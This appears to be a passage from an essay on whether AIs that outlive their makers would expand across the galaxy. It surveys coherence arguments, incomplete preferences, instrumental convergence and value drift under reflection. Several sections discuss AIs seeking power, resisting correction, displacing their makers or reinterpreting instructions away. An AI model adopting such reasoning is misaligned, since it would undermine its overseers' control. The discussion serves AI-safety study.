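Gustafsson limits this kind of escape by counting two outcomes as the same if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. Without some such rule, he points out, one could excuse any sequence of choices by describing the outcomes more finely. The rule is more useful for judging whether an agent is irrational than for predicting what an AI will do, since an AI might care about distinctions that a rational agent would ignore.

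*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between consistency and the pursuit of goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, looks for that connection inside the agent. For example, two parked cars might each have a couple inside. One couple are enjoying a chat, while the other are stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple have a reason to resolve their disagreement, and when they do, their car will probably move.

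In her AI example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership without the morning classes. An observer could invent a utility function that favours exactly this sequence. But suppose the assistant actually wants its user to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently in each comparison. Then by its own standards it is giving away money for nothing, so it has a reason to change.

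Grace is arguing about what is likely, whereas Shah was arguing about what is logically possible. Consistency can make the twitching robot unlikely without ruling it out. Grace expects an agent that makes its preferences consistent to end up with preferences close to its original ones. If it sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes demands fifteen, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as wanting to ride a dolphin. It will also pursue its aims more effectively, as a company does when it stops rotating through three chief executives with different plans.

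This is a good argument that consistency makes an agent more forceful, which could matter for a project as long as settling a galaxy. However, it gives no reason to expect the agent's goals to become larger. The agent that settles on twelve blue balls wastes fewer of them, but it doesn't start to care about balls on other planets. If anything, Grace's expectation that agents end up near their starting points suggests that their goals won't grow, at least when they change only because they are losing resources.

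Contextual motives may escape the pressure completely. Grace considers an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Like the man who eats meat only when his hosts serve it, this agent has nothing to correct. She adds that its makers might still want to change it, since someone who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball will be annoyed to find that the AI paid $15 on a Tuesday. She also lists competition with more consistent agents as a source of pressure. An AI that had outlived its makers and had no rivals would face neither of these pressures, so only its own dissatisfaction could push it towards consistency.

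### Preferences with gaps

For years, papers on AI safety claimed that any agent which cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) finds that none of the theorems cited for this claim proves it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show how an agent can accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict its degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments come closest to proving the claim, but they depend on assumptions about how agents choose, so their conclusions are not theorems.

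Elliott Thornley mainly challenges completeness. His example of a gap is someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg (A) against a long-lost wedding album (B). She prefers A to the same egg with a dollar less (A-minus), but she cannot rank either against B.

Suppose she holds A and is offered B in exchange. She has no preference against the swap, so she may accept. She may then accept A-minus for B for the same reason. She now has the egg, but a dollar less than she started with. Her preferences allowed her to make both swaps but didn't require it.

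Thornley proposes a simple rule for the agent. Once she has turned down an option, she must never choose anything she likes less than that option. If she has given up A for B, she can keep B but cannot trade it for A-minus. This prevents the loss without requiring her to form a preference between A and B.

Thornley shows that the rule never forces her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she can predict her own later choices. She would give up A only if at least one option ahead was no worse to her than A, and the rule still allows that option. If she preferred a forbidden option to it, then by transitivity she would also prefer A to it, because she likes every forbidden option less than A. But the allowed option was no worse to her than A, so she can't prefer a forbidden option to it.

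*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns the remedy into a general decision rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. Roughly, the agent rules out any available plan that is worse than another, and never picks a plan that was already worse than another at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that such an agent cannot be forced into a sure loss and will not accept one voluntarily. The result extends to decisions under uncertainty and doesn't require the agent to fill the gaps in its preferences.

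Gustafsson still thinks that rationality requires completeness. His arguments rely on what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that what an agent should choose now depends only on the options still open to it. An agent that refuses A-minus because it once gave up A violates this principle, since A is no longer available and A-minus is no worse for the agent than for someone who never had A. Gustafsson also argues that agents who avoid money pumps by resolutely sticking to a plan face other problems.

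The principle is attractive as an account of rationality, but the question here is what an AI will do, and an AI could easily keep a list of the options it has turned down. An AI that noticed its drift from A to A-minus could stop the loss either by ranking the egg against the album or by adopting Thornley's rule, and the loss alone gives it no reason to prefer either solution. Thornley also notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness.

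### The case for filling the gaps

Avoiding losses may not be enough to make an agent keep its gaps, if it could do better still by closing them. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that it often could. John Wentworth had earlier defended agents with incomplete preferences, and changed his mind. The new argument treats such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Two people share a pizza and rate the toppings like this:

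| Diner | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about whether anchovy is better or worse than those two. If they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the trade. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. So they never get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy, even though both would gain from ending up with pepperoni.

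John and David can sign a contract before the offers arrive. John gives up his veto over switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto over switching from anchovy to pepperoni. If one concession would come up more often, they can make it apply only with some probability. Suppose that in 100 dinners John's concession would turn 10 mushroom pizzas into anchovy, while David's would turn 20 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. Letting David's concession apply half the time makes both numbers 10. The number of anchovy pizzas then stays the same, 10 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, and each person gains an average of 0.1 points per dinner. The committee now ranks every topping, as a single maximiser would.

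Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and list its weak points. The two diners look far ahead when they sign the contract but judge each trade only by the next pizza. They must also agree about which offers are likely to come. Petersen's agents compare whole plans from the start. If such an agent expected an offer of pepperoni, it could accept the anchovy first, so it would have less to gain from a contract.

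In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth replied that this only moves the change to the beginning, when the agent picks one of several acceptable plans. From then on, it behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen answers that choosing arbitrarily is different from preferring. His example is a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone the other way. He also proves that when an agent discovers options it had never thought of, some of the gaps in its preferences always remain. For example, an agent that can rank jobs within medicine and within music, but not across the two, will still choose arbitrarily between the best medical job and the best musical one.

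For the Fermi paradox, what the agent does matters more than whether we call it a preference. Suppose an AI cannot rank staying at home against settling the galaxy. If it keeps what it has unless it prefers a change, as the pizza committee did before the contract, it stays. If it picks arbitrarily, like the mule, it might go. If 100 AIs each decided by coin toss, the chance that all of them would stay is less than one in a million trillion trillion. So a gap in an AI's preferences keeps it at home only if the AI also tends to leave things as they are.

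A contract between parts of an AI could remove even that habit. One part might want to send out probes, while another vetoes this because it objects to using six hours of the star's power on them. If the first part can offer something in return for lifting the veto, such as more energy for the rest of the century, both may gain. The AI would then expand even though neither part's goals had become larger.

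### Agents that never feel the pressure

An agent can correct an inconsistency only if it has some tendency to notice and mind it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a machine built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North", which together could reliably tidy a house. She sees no pressure on this machine to become more consistent, unless some of its reflexes happen to make it think about improving itself. It regularly produces a tidy house, but it doesn't search for new ways to do so.

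The shards from the first section are somewhat like these reflexes, but an AI could also have a shard for examining its own motives. Children learn to examine theirs, and developers reward AI models for catching their own mistakes. A machine with only household reflexes is therefore a better model of simple systems than of an AI that could dismantle a planet.

Repairs can also fail. In Grace's example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. Noticing that it ranks oranges sometimes above and sometimes below pears, it decides to value them equally. But it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, and it now treats bananas, oranges and pears as equal, so the cycle remains. A fruit seller could charge it for three swaps per cycle before the repair, and can still charge for two. Grace guesses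 that useless repairs are rarer than useful ones, but a series of local repairs need not lead to a sensible overall goal, and the result may depend on which conflict the agent notices first.

How strong this pressure is in practice is an open question. Grace points out that it has not made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years. Many people still violate the independence axiom in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. In a 2025 discussion under *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an essay on why advanced AI may resist correction, one commenter argued that evolution has optimised animals for a very long time without making them anything like expected utility maximisers, partly because computation uses energy. Another replied that an AI capable enough to invent important technology quickly would naturally tend to modify itself to avoid money pumps. A third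 said the question was empirical and that he was extremely unsure of the answer.

The comparison with animals is weaker than it looks, because an animal cannot edit its own preferences. An AI that could edit its preferences would need little effort to repair each inconsistency, and over a million years even a weak incentive might be enough to remove them. But the incentive shrinks as the AI makes repairs. Once the most wasteful preference cycles are gone, the remaining inconsistencies may waste fewer resources than it would take to find them.

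### A consistent agent can want one garden

Suppose an AI wants a garden and nothing else. Measure resources, *x*, in gardens' worth, and let its utility be

*u*(*x*) = *x* when *x* is below 1, and *u*(*x*) = 1 when *x* is 1 or more.

This agent satisfies all four axioms. It can rank any two lotteries by their expected utility, so its preferences are complete and contain no cycles, and no dean could pump money out of it. It values a coin toss between nothing and 760 million gardens at 0.5, the same as half a garden for certain. It would keep the one garden it has rather than take that coin toss, or any other gamble that might leave it with less than one garden. An agent whose utility rises with the logarithm of its resources, as in the curves fitted to some of today's language models, is just as consistent, but it also wants the galaxies.

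The axioms treat both agents alike, so becoming more consistent cannot by itself turn the first into the second. Grace notes in passing that a utility function may be easily satiable or concern only the near future. A consistent agent could also care only about a single planet, or only about what happens on Tuesdays. If an agent's goals do grow, the cause must be something else, perhaps a preference for simpler values.

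Filling gaps in an agent's preferences is a partial exception. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argued that complete preferences are at odds with narrow agents, because an AI that ranked everything might try to settle the Israeli-Palestinian conflict when asked only to code a website. Completeness doesn't strictly require this, since the AI could be exactly indifferent to the conflict. But a small consideration can break exact indifference. Someone who is indifferent between the egg and the album will take whichever comes with an extra dollar, whereas someone with a gap between them may ignore the dollar.

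The same would be true of distant galaxies. An AI whose preferences don't rank staying against going might ignore a slight reason to leave. After completing its preferences, it would act on that reason if nothing outweighed it. It would act just as readily on a slight reason to stay, so completing its preferences makes small considerations decisive without favouring expansion. But if travel takes as few resources as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate, the considerations against going might be very small.

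### Would it seek resources anyway?

Even the gardener might find a use for other stars. Grace describes a thermostat that gets better at keeping one room at 68 degrees until it is buying up research and building a vast mining empire. The room stays the same size, and the thermostat uses all this to make the temperature a little more certain. If the garden has a 99.9% chance of surviving and armed outposts around nearby stars would raise that to 99.99%, the outposts add 0.0009 to expected utility. A maximiser would take that gain unless the outposts brought a greater danger of their own, while a satisficing agent, which accepts anything good enough, could ignore it.

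This is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as survival and resources. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three increasingly strong claims that people often conflate: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

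An AI could take control of one planet and stop, so visible expansion requires something else. Thorstad's example also fits the AIs at issue here less well. They have already destroyed or displaced their makers, so they are the ones whose scruples failed. And if the galaxy is empty, taking its resources is less like robbing a bank than like picking up coins in a deserted street. For an AI with scruples about harming others, there would be no victims, or at least none it could see.

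The best-known mathematical case for instrumental convergence comes from Alexander Turner, later one of the developers of shard theory, and several colleagues. In their 2021 model, an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in *s*, *V*\* is the total reward from the best course of action starting from *s*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. They prove that states with more options have more power under most ways of reshuffling the rewards among the states.

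For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places, either of which it can occupy for ever. If we randomly assign three different rewards to shutdown and the two places, the largest lands in the room two times out of three, so the agent does better by staying switched on in most cases. By the same reasoning, a universe with hundreds of millions of reachable galaxies would contain nearly all the best places for most agents.

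Thorstad answers with an example called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. The agent can never leave this network and does nothing there but count sheep. With 98 such states and the same two-place room, the largest reward is in Dreamland 98 times out of 100. Either most agents would choose to count sheep for ever, or a sensible agent would see that the 98 states are much the same and refuse to count them separately. The second answer is more plausible, but it also undermines the original count. An AI that wants one garden could likewise see 760 million galaxies as copies of the same irrelevant place.

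He also doubts that reshuffling rewards reveals much about the agents people would build. A man might score helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it wasn't luck that he didn't become one, because his upbringing and ability to learn made the swap unlikely. Training likewise favours some goals over others, so counting all possible goals equally is a poor guide to what an AI will want. But training could favour open-ended goals as easily as modest ones, so this doesn't settle whether an AI would want to expand.

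*Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) considers what a superintelligent agent called Sia would tend to choose if her desires were drawn at random, with no reason to expect her to prefer one possible world to another. When she has two options, she is equally likely to favour either, whatever they are. When she has more than two, she is biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards options that give her more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or self-improvement.

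The bias against chance is real but mild. When Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, an option becomes more likely to be her favourite as √(Σ*p*²) rises, where the *p*s are the probabilities of the worlds it could lead to. This value is 1 for an option that leads to one world for certain, and 0.5 for an option that leads to any of four worlds with equal probability. If Sia can choose between one certain option and two of the four-way gambles, with no worlds in common, she picks the certain one about 40% of the time and each gamble about 30%.

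Settling other galaxies would give Sia many more choices later but also leave much more to chance. In an online discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow said of a similar conflict that he had "no idea which of these biases will win out".

Gallow's method of drawing an agent's desires at random is open to doubt, because it assumes that how much the agent likes one world is no guide to how much it likes any other. Real agents value similar worlds similarly. Someone who enjoys a world with a thousand wheat fields will probably enjoy one with a thousand and one. If many goals are like that, resources will be useful more often than Gallow's model implies. Gallow has replied that anyone who rejects his distribution should say which one to use instead. That is a fair demand, but nobody can meet it for AIs built by unknown species.

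Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of the two leading kinds of account supports the dangerous version. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the part about goal preservation, which Gallow's model partly supports. They argue that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent whose goals became larger or smaller would not have made a mistake about means.

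None of this removes the gardener's reason to build outposts, which depends more on its surroundings than on its goals. Watching the neighbouring stars reduces the danger if rivals or stray asteroids threaten the garden. But if there are few such threats, the self-copying machines may be the greater risk, because an error in one of them could lead to machines that return home without any concern for gardens.

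## How could reflection widen or narrow what an agent wants?

When an agent's motives conflict, reflecting on them may lead it to want much more than it did before, or less. An agent that wants one garden, and whose preferences are already consistent, has no such conflict to resolve.

### Simpler values and narrower ones

Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how values could grow in this way. Ngo expects agents to come to treat their narrower values as special cases of broader ones, much as physicists now treat Newton's laws of motion as a special case of Einstein's theory. Someone upset by a polluted river, a felled forest and a dwindling herd may come to think of herself as an environmentalist, and then she will also care about reefs she has never seen.

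What an agent wants after reflection depends on both simplicity, which favours having a few values that cover many cases, and conservatism, in Ngo's sense, which favours keeping the values and goals the agent already has. An agent that cared only about simplicity might end up with no values at all, since that is the simplest option. If it cared only about conservatism, it would never change. The table gives Ngo's examples of values an AI might learn in training and what it might turn them into.

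| Values from training | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Emotional connections with people, appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
| Curiosity, access to tools, stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Human morality, coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
| Obedience, human morality | Doing what the person would have wanted in some idealised setting |
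| Obedience, appearing trustworthy | Getting high reward |
| Getting high reward | Making as many as possible of some molecular pattern |

An AI that wants power over the world could come to want every galaxy within reach, but one that wants influence over people gains nothing from an empty galaxy unless it puts people there.

One commenter found it more plausible that an AI would seek power only as a means to other goals, as political campaigners do. Ngo replied that an AI's final goals will probably be related to what its training rewarded, which probably includes curiosity, tools and resources. An AI that wants power only to protect a garden can stop seeking it once the garden is safe, but one that wants power for its own sake may never have enough.

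Ngo also describes the opposite process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. Suppose an AI learns to value resources in general, and its developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. There, wanting money earns as much reward as wanting resources. If wanting money is also simpler, the broader value may disappear. Similarly, some people start out wanting a successful career and end up caring mainly about one particular ambition.

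Merging some values can strengthen the case for dropping others. If an AI merges nine of its ten values into one, the tenth makes up a large part of the remaining complexity, so dropping it simplifies a lot. The effect on the AI's ambitions depends on which value it drops. Losing a scruple about taking what might belong to others removes a reason not to expand into space, but the AI would have less reason to expand if it dropped its only interest in distant stars.

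Ngo doubts that values would shrink to something as absurd as the molecular patterns in the last row. An AI whose values were still close to its training tasks would find such a goal alien, and would resist the change if it were nearly as conservative as a human. It might be more conservative, because artificial networks can be much larger than brains and have less need to save space. Simplicity also depends on the concepts an agent already uses. Even a superintelligence would think about the world at many scales, so "power" or "intelligence" could be nearly as simple for it as a pattern of molecules, and "human flourishing" might be only slightly more complex.

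These are good reasons to expect less absurd goals, but only the point about conservatism is a reason to expect smaller ones. An AI that maximized intelligence would have as much reason to want the galaxies as one that maximized molecular patterns. Ngo adds that people rarely try to systematize their taste in food, and that AIs may systematize their values much less than people do.

Training could cause these changes without any reflection, because it tends to favour simple solutions. An AI could also reason about which new values would best fit its old ones, and only this process could continue after its developers were gone. Another commenter thought Ngo's account was better at explaining what an AI would be like just after training than what it would eventually do with the galaxy. Ngo answered that the account describes how human values change when people reflect, and asked why AIs should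 be different.

### One assistant, two outcomes

Suppose training leaves a coding assistant with three motives. Messy code makes it want to tidy up, a waiting user makes it want to earn thanks, and an unfamiliar problem makes it want to learn. All three are contextual, meaning they are active only during a job, so the assistant wants nothing between jobs.

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for a one-line repair in an old program. The assistant wants to rewrite the whole program, to send the repair at once, and to spend a week studying some strange software that the program depends on. It can't do all three, so it looks for what they have in common. It decides that each would leave things better ordered or better understood, and adopts "increase order and understanding" as a principle. In this case, it makes the repair and adds a short note about the strange software.

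Years later, the assistant thinks about a barren moon. Sorting the moon's minerals and mapping its interior would increase order and understanding, so the principle supports doing both. But the moon has no code or users, and the assistant feels no desire to do either.

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) lists four things people can do when a principle clashes with their intuition about a case. They can ignore the intuition, put off judging the case, change the principle, or change how closely a case must resemble familiar ones before the principle applies.

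If the assistant ignores its lack of interest, it goes to the moon. The next moon and the next star offer just as much, so the assistant now has an open-ended value of very wide scope. It may also decide that users' thanks mattered only as a sign that it had made something clearer, in which case it no longer needs users.

If it changes the principle instead, it adds the words "in the work that users bring me". Similar amendments limit it to tidying only the files that a job touches and learning only what the job requires. It ends up with a list of narrow commitments, and when there are no more users, it has nothing left to do.

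The assistant reflects in the same way on both paths until it considers the moon. The paths then differ in whether it corrects its principle or its lack of interest.

Conservatism does not necessarily favour the narrow path. Sorting the moon's minerals would not frustrate any of the three original motives, because none of them applies there. To have a reason to object, the assistant would need a motive against meddling in things outside its job. An AI that is merely indifferent to distant places is therefore more likely to interfere with them than one that values restraint.

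### Why replace the old motives at all?

A commenter on Ngo's essay asked why an agent that valued X, Y and Z for their own sake would rewrite itself to value W just because W would produce all three. It might use W as a shortcut, but it would keep checking that W still served X, Y and Z. For example, an agent that cares only about Alice and Bob might find that the best way to help them is to improve the whole economy. It would still care only about those two, even though millions of other people benefited. If the assistant used its principle only as a shortcut, it would see that nothing on the moon served its three motives, and it would not go there.

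The commenter imagined an agent that wants a certain gear to turn once a minute, and saw no reason for this to change as the agent learned how the rest of the machine worked. Ngo answered that old values are often too vague to keep as they are. If the gear's atoms are gradually replaced, for example, the agent has to decide what counts as the same gear, and "whichever gear drives the piston" may be the simplest answer. He expects agents to systematize if they value simplicity, or if they have an incomplete picture of the world and want clear preferences across a wide range of situations.

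Ngo is probably right that vague values need some revision. But the agent in his example made its goal clearer without extending it beyond the one gear it already cared about. The assistant could do the same by limiting its principle to users' work.

Another commenter questioned whether an agent needs to resolve its conflicts, since it could act on whichever motive felt stronger at the moment, as people do all the time. Someone else suggested that an agent could settle each clash with a special rule for that kind of situation, and compared this to chess experts, whose rules become more detailed and full of exceptions as they improve. Ngo thinks highly capable minds will probably have ways to notice and correct thinking that doesn't make sense. But acting on the stronger motive isn't obviously a mistake, unless the agent also wants its choices to follow from some principle or keeps losing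 things it values.

For the assistant, following the stronger motive would mean staying at home, because none of its motives are active between jobs. Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, doubts that an AI could stay like this for long. Sooner or later, its current goal will be to pursue that same goal as well as possible. If the AI has lasting memory, it may realise that this requires making the goal permanent. Even if the chance of this happening on any given day were only one in 10,000, the chance of it happening within a century would be about 97%.

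In one of Herd's examples, an AI resolves to put everything it has into a research report. Once it finishes the report, it can go back to following its motives from moment to moment, until another goal takes hold. If the goal is open-ended, the AI never finishes and so never goes back. Over a long enough time, an AI like the one in the example would therefore tend to end up with an open-ended goal, even if such goals rarely took hold. That permanent goal could still be narrow in scope, such as endlessly polishing the same report.

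### Will language models question their goals?

Herd expects AI agents built on language models to think about their goals without being asked to. In his example, a near-future agent assembling product reviews sorts real reviews from fake ones. It then asks why it was doing that, and remembers that it was judging the product. It asks why again, and remembers that a user had asked it to. The next question is why it does what users ask. Developers want an agent to keep track of its reasons, and it is hard to train it to stop just before this last question.

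An agent that reflected on what it wants would find no clear answer, because its highest goals are not written down but implicit in the network's billions of learned numbers. Training discourages the agent from abandoning its task, but this pressure fades once the agent stops abandoning it in training. Herd therefore expects the habit of staying on task to be only just strong enough for the situations that training covered.

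He lists many conclusions that such an agent might reach. Some are harmless, such as deciding that its goal really is to follow instructions. He imagines another agent that thinks about a wider range of situations and applies its training to be helpful, harmless and honest to insects, or to everything within reach, and helps them all into some ideal state whether they like it or not. He also imagines agents that conclude the opposite, that they have many tiny goals, such as showing empathy when a speaker is upset or discussing pivot tables when a user brings them up. He doesn't claim to know which conclusion is more likely.

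Most children who are kind at ten are still kind at twenty. Herd thinks this is partly because the brain mechanisms behind empathy and social reward keep working as they grow up. Language models have no such mechanisms, so he expects that reasoning could more easily lead them to reinterpret their goals.

A commenter objected that thinking about a goal doesn't necessarily change it. People can't stop feeling thirsty just by deciding they don't want to. Developers have put enormous amounts of computing power into training models to follow instructions, so this motive may be just as hard to argue away, although a model could still misinterpret it. Another commenter expected the behaviour of today's models to continue in a more intense form, partly because a model's memory cannot easily override what it learned in training.

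The comparison with thirst suggests that an AI is less likely to discard the motive to follow instructions. But water satisfies thirst, and people agree on what water is, while the meaning of an instruction is open to interpretation. An AI that had outlived its makers would also receive no new instructions. The motive might then have no effect, or the AI might start asking what its makers would have wanted, which could be anything from a quiet planet to a galaxy full of their descendants.

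### Strange goals and large goals

In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that reflection is likely to make an AI's goals more alien (*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*). An AI can use only its current preferences to judge what it should want in future. Evolution shaped people to spread their genes, but people who learn this don't usually decide to spend their lives donating to sperm banks. They would rather love a few children, and they judge the alternative by that preference.

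Small differences early on could also have large effects later. Yudkowsky and Soares know several adults who trace their personal philosophy to a single thought they had one day when they were about six. If something had interrupted that thought, it might not have come back. An AI's early reflections could be just as accidental. For example, an AI that isn't fond of its own curiosity might remove it after learning to calculate which investigations are worthwhile.

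Eventually, an AI may reach a reflective equilibrium, in which further reflection no longer changes its values in any important way. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. An AI has a reason to improve bad predictions, because they get in the way of almost any goal. But when this AI examines its love of giant cheesecakes, it sees that the love leads to giant cheesecakes, which it wants, so it has no reason to see the goal as a defect.

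This is a strong argument that the goals could be strange, but it doesn't show that they would be large. An AI that wants exactly one giant cheesecake approves of its goal as firmly as an AI that wants as many as possible. It would even have a reason to refuse to become more ambitious, since it might then neglect the one cheesecake it cares about now. So if an AI judges possible future preferences by its current ones, small, settled goals will tend to stay small. Goals are more likely to grow earlier, while the AI is still deciding how to interpret its motives.

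Unpredictability does support the prediction of expansion in another way. If AIs' final goals vary independently and enough civilisations build AIs, even a small share of expansive goals would probably lead to a visible expansion somewhere. But goals we can't predict may still all be alike if reflection follows a general rule that nobody has discovered yet.

### When the world turns out to be larger

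An AI may also have to rethink a goal because its understanding of the world has changed. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects. Before it can plan, it has to work out what its goal means in the new theory.

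De Blanc proposes a way to translate the goal. For each state *x* in the new picture, the agent assigns probabilities φ(*y*|*x*) to the states *y* in the old picture that it might correspond to. The new utility is the average of the old ones:

*U*ₙₑw(*x*) = Σ φ(*y*|*x*) *U*ₒₗd(*y*).

The agent also makes a translation in the opposite direction. It chooses the two translations so that the pictures match as closely as possible in their predictions of what will happen after every action and what the agent will observe.

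He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. In the best of ten runs, the translation matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right end. The translation split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle positions.

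Because each new utility is an average of old ones, it can never be higher than the highest old one. Suppose the four old positions in the corridor were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. The five new ones are then worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3, so the most the agent can get is still 3. An AI that translated its goals this way could discover billions of galaxies without having any more at stake.

But the AI would still have to decide which new situations match the best old one. Suppose the coding assistant first knew only one computer network, and wanted all the code there to be tidy. After it discovers the rest of the universe, it could want tidy code in that network or tidy code everywhere. These were the same thing when the network was all it knew, so its past choices can't show which one it wanted. A goal can therefore turn out to have a very wide scope that the agent's past behaviour didn't reveal.

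De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models of the world. An AI might also fail to find any translation. According to an online encyclopedia entry on *ontological crisis*, such an AI could lose all ability to understand the world and pose no threat. An AI that could not understand the world would not settle galaxies either.

### Bargains among motives

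An agent could also settle conflicts between its motives through a kind of bargaining, without looking for a principle behind them. *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (2014) models negotiation as mutual persuasion. Each of two parties revises its position by accepting some of the other's demands, until what they have in common is exactly what they have accepted from each other.

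Applied to motives, this suggests that systematization can widen what an agent wants in a way that bargaining usually doesn't. A bargain among the assistant's motives could have it answer the user first, tidy only the files involved, and use any spare time to learn. The bargain is likely to lead to expansion into space only if at least one motive already extends that far, or if the assistant needs to expand to satisfy its motives. Systematization, as Ngo describes it, can give the assistant a want that none of its motives included before.

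Reflection may have more than one possible end point. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) studies agents that influence one another's preferences. When each agent keeps a fixed point of reference but takes its standard of quality from the others, the agents need not agree, and two agents can have three stable outcomes. When each agent instead keeps a fixed standard of quality and takes its point of reference from the others, they all end up favouring the same options. If motives behave like these agents, those that keep their original points of reference could remain different indefinitely.

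A settlement can also be very unequal. Ngo warns that some motives could form a coalition that leaves others with almost no power. For example, a person who values honesty for its own sake may come to value it only for its good effects, and then lie whenever it is useful. A commenter added that an agent might save effort by deleting a motive that always loses. In the commenter's example, a psychopath who loves money and power would also get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. The thrill never outweighs what he would lose, so he trains himself out of the urge.

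This is another way wants could shrink. As long as an AI cannot leave its planet, an interest in distant stars will lose to every motive it can act on. If the AI deletes that interest to save effort, the interest will be gone when spaceflight becomes possible. A more careful AI would realise that the interest had lost only because of its circumstances, and might keep it in a form that switches on when the opportunity arises. The commenter also suggested this for motives that sometimes win.

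### Would different AIs end up with the same values?

Reflective equilibrium is also the name of a method that philosophers use to bring their principles and their judgements about particular cases into agreement. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a formal model that a computer can run. An agent starts with a set of commitments, which are sentences that it accepts, and looks for a theory that systematizes them. It gives each combination of commitments and theory a score:

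score = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness.

Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is higher when the theory has few principles and many implications, and faithfulness is higher when the agent keeps its original commitments. The weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to 1. The agent finds the best theory for its commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops.

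They illustrate it with two rival principles and five other sentences, using weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1. In one case, an agent starts with three commitments that all follow from one principle. It adopts that principle and everything else that follows from it, and ends up with six commitments. In another case, the agent drops a commitment that its new theory doesn't support, much as Ngo's AI might drop its tenth value. In a third, both principles fit the starting commitments equally well, so the agent adopts one at random.

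In this model, faithfulness does little to limit new commitments, because the agent loses points for dropping or denying an original commitment but not for adding others. It also gains points for a theory with more implications, so an assistant that reflected this way would have a reason to include the moon in its principle, unless one of its original commitments was to leave such places alone. But a principle can have many implications without having a wide scope. A rule about one garden could have thousands, all about that garden. The model is also meant to explain how reflection can justify a view, so it's only a rough guide to what an AI would do.

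Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used this model to test whether different starting points lead to the same equilibrium. In his simulations, 13,621 of 26,000 random starting points reached an equilibrium that met all the model's conditions. About 77% of these could reach only one such equilibrium, and the rest could reach several, depending on how the agent broke ties. Freivogel then compared pairs of agents that started with different commitments about the same topic and could each reach only one equilibrium. Only 648 of 2,444 pairs, or about 27%, reached the same one.

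Reflection brought the agents closer together. The share of pairs whose commitments were compatible rose from 7% to 31%. Freivogel also ran every possible set of starting commitments for each of 30 artificial topics. In a typical topic, about 870 starting sets led to an equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria.

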